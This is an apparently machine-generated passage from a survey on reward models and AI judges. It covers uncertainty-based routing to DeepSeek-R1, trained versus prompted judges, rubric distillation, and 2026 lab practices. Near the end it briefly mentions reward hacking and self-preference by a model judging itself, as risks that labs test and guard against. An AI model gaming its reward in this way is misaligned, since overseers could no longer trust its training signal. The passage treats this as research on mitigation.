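where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that makes $u$ larger for features that the training data covered poorly. If the second term is 0.5, $u$ is 1.22, and if it is 1, $u$ is 1.41. With a threshold of 1.35, only the latter pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. This is different from sending every close call. Two equally good responses can be a close call on familiar ground, where a stronger judge has little to add.

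The table compares this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
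| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 takes longer to judge uncertain pairs, but on RewardBench, sending it those pairs still gave higher accuracy than sending it random pairs for the same total time. Sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

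Routing by uncertainty misses the reward model's errors on pairs that look familiar to it. With 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the hard pairs was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. On RewardBench's safety questions, sending 42.5% of all pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random selection raised it to 91.6%. An overseer using this design should therefore also send the stronger judge a random sample of the cases where the reward model is confident.

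The mixture can supply rewards during training because Xu and colleagues' method needs only the differences in reward between responses. For each of $K$ responses to a prompt, the method averages the estimated differences from the other $K-1$, and each estimate can come from either the reward model or the judge, DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues convert a clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 into a large fixed difference and a tie into zero.

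The judge helped much less in training than on the benchmarks. When 18.3% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, was 29.8%. It was 28.1% without the judge and 28.5% when a similar number of comparisons went to the judge at random. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences are weak evidence of an improvement.

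### Training on labels from the same task

Training becomes more attractive if people have already labelled many examples of the task. Chi and colleagues had 20,160 pairs of websites with votes from users of Arena, a platform for comparing AI models. They trained a reward model from Qwen-3.5-9B and tested it on 6,858 later pairs, which included more advanced websites. It matched the votes 70.8% of the time according to their results section, or 70.2% according to their introduction. Gemini 3 Flash, the best prompted judge, scored 69.1%.

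The lead is 1.7 or 1.1 points, depending on which figure is right. If the two methods disagreed on 30% of pairs, the 95% interval would extend about 1.3 points either side, so only the 1.7-point lead would be distinguishable from zero. Chi and colleagues didn't report results for a prompted Qwen-3.5-9B, so we can't tell how much training improved that model. The result does show that a fairly small reward model can replace a prompted judge on this task at a lower cost per verdict.

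Better evidence mattered at least as much as training. Showing Gemini 3 Flash a recording of the website in use, along with the code, raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1%. Recordings made no clear difference for GPT 5.6 Luna, the other prompted judge. The source of the labels matters too, because a reward model trained on Arena users' votes learns what those users like after a few minutes with a site, which may not include security.

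Developers can also train a judge to apply written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this because medium-sized models often struggle with complex rubrics. Several frontier models score each response on every criterion, and the median becomes the training label. If three of them give 0.5, 1 and 1, the smaller judge learns to give 1. This keeps the criteria readable and lowers the cost, but the smaller judge can learn any mistake that most of the frontier models share.

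### What AI laboratories reported in 2026

Laboratories' documents from 2026 show both kinds of grading in use, often in one system. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes using fixed rules to grade tasks with checkable solutions, and generative reward models, which judge in text, to grade general tasks. These models assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of the output by the company's criteria. Moonshot also uses them in coding and search, in addition to checking results. It uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking and overfitting to a single set of preferences.

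The alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 includes investigations of reward hacking (Anthropic, 2026). Another Anthropic system card separately covers monitoring a model's behaviour during training and testing it for reward hacking afterwards. Both checks are useful whether the reward comes from a prompted judge or a trained reward model.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing scalar reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped them for tasks that are hard to verify and now uses rubrics with a generative reward model. The model in training acts as its own judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but its description of the method gives no accuracy figures for the judge. The judge can use all of the model's reasoning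 ability, but self-preference and shared errors are hardest to avoid when the judge and the model it grades are the same network, so an independent check on the results is especially important.
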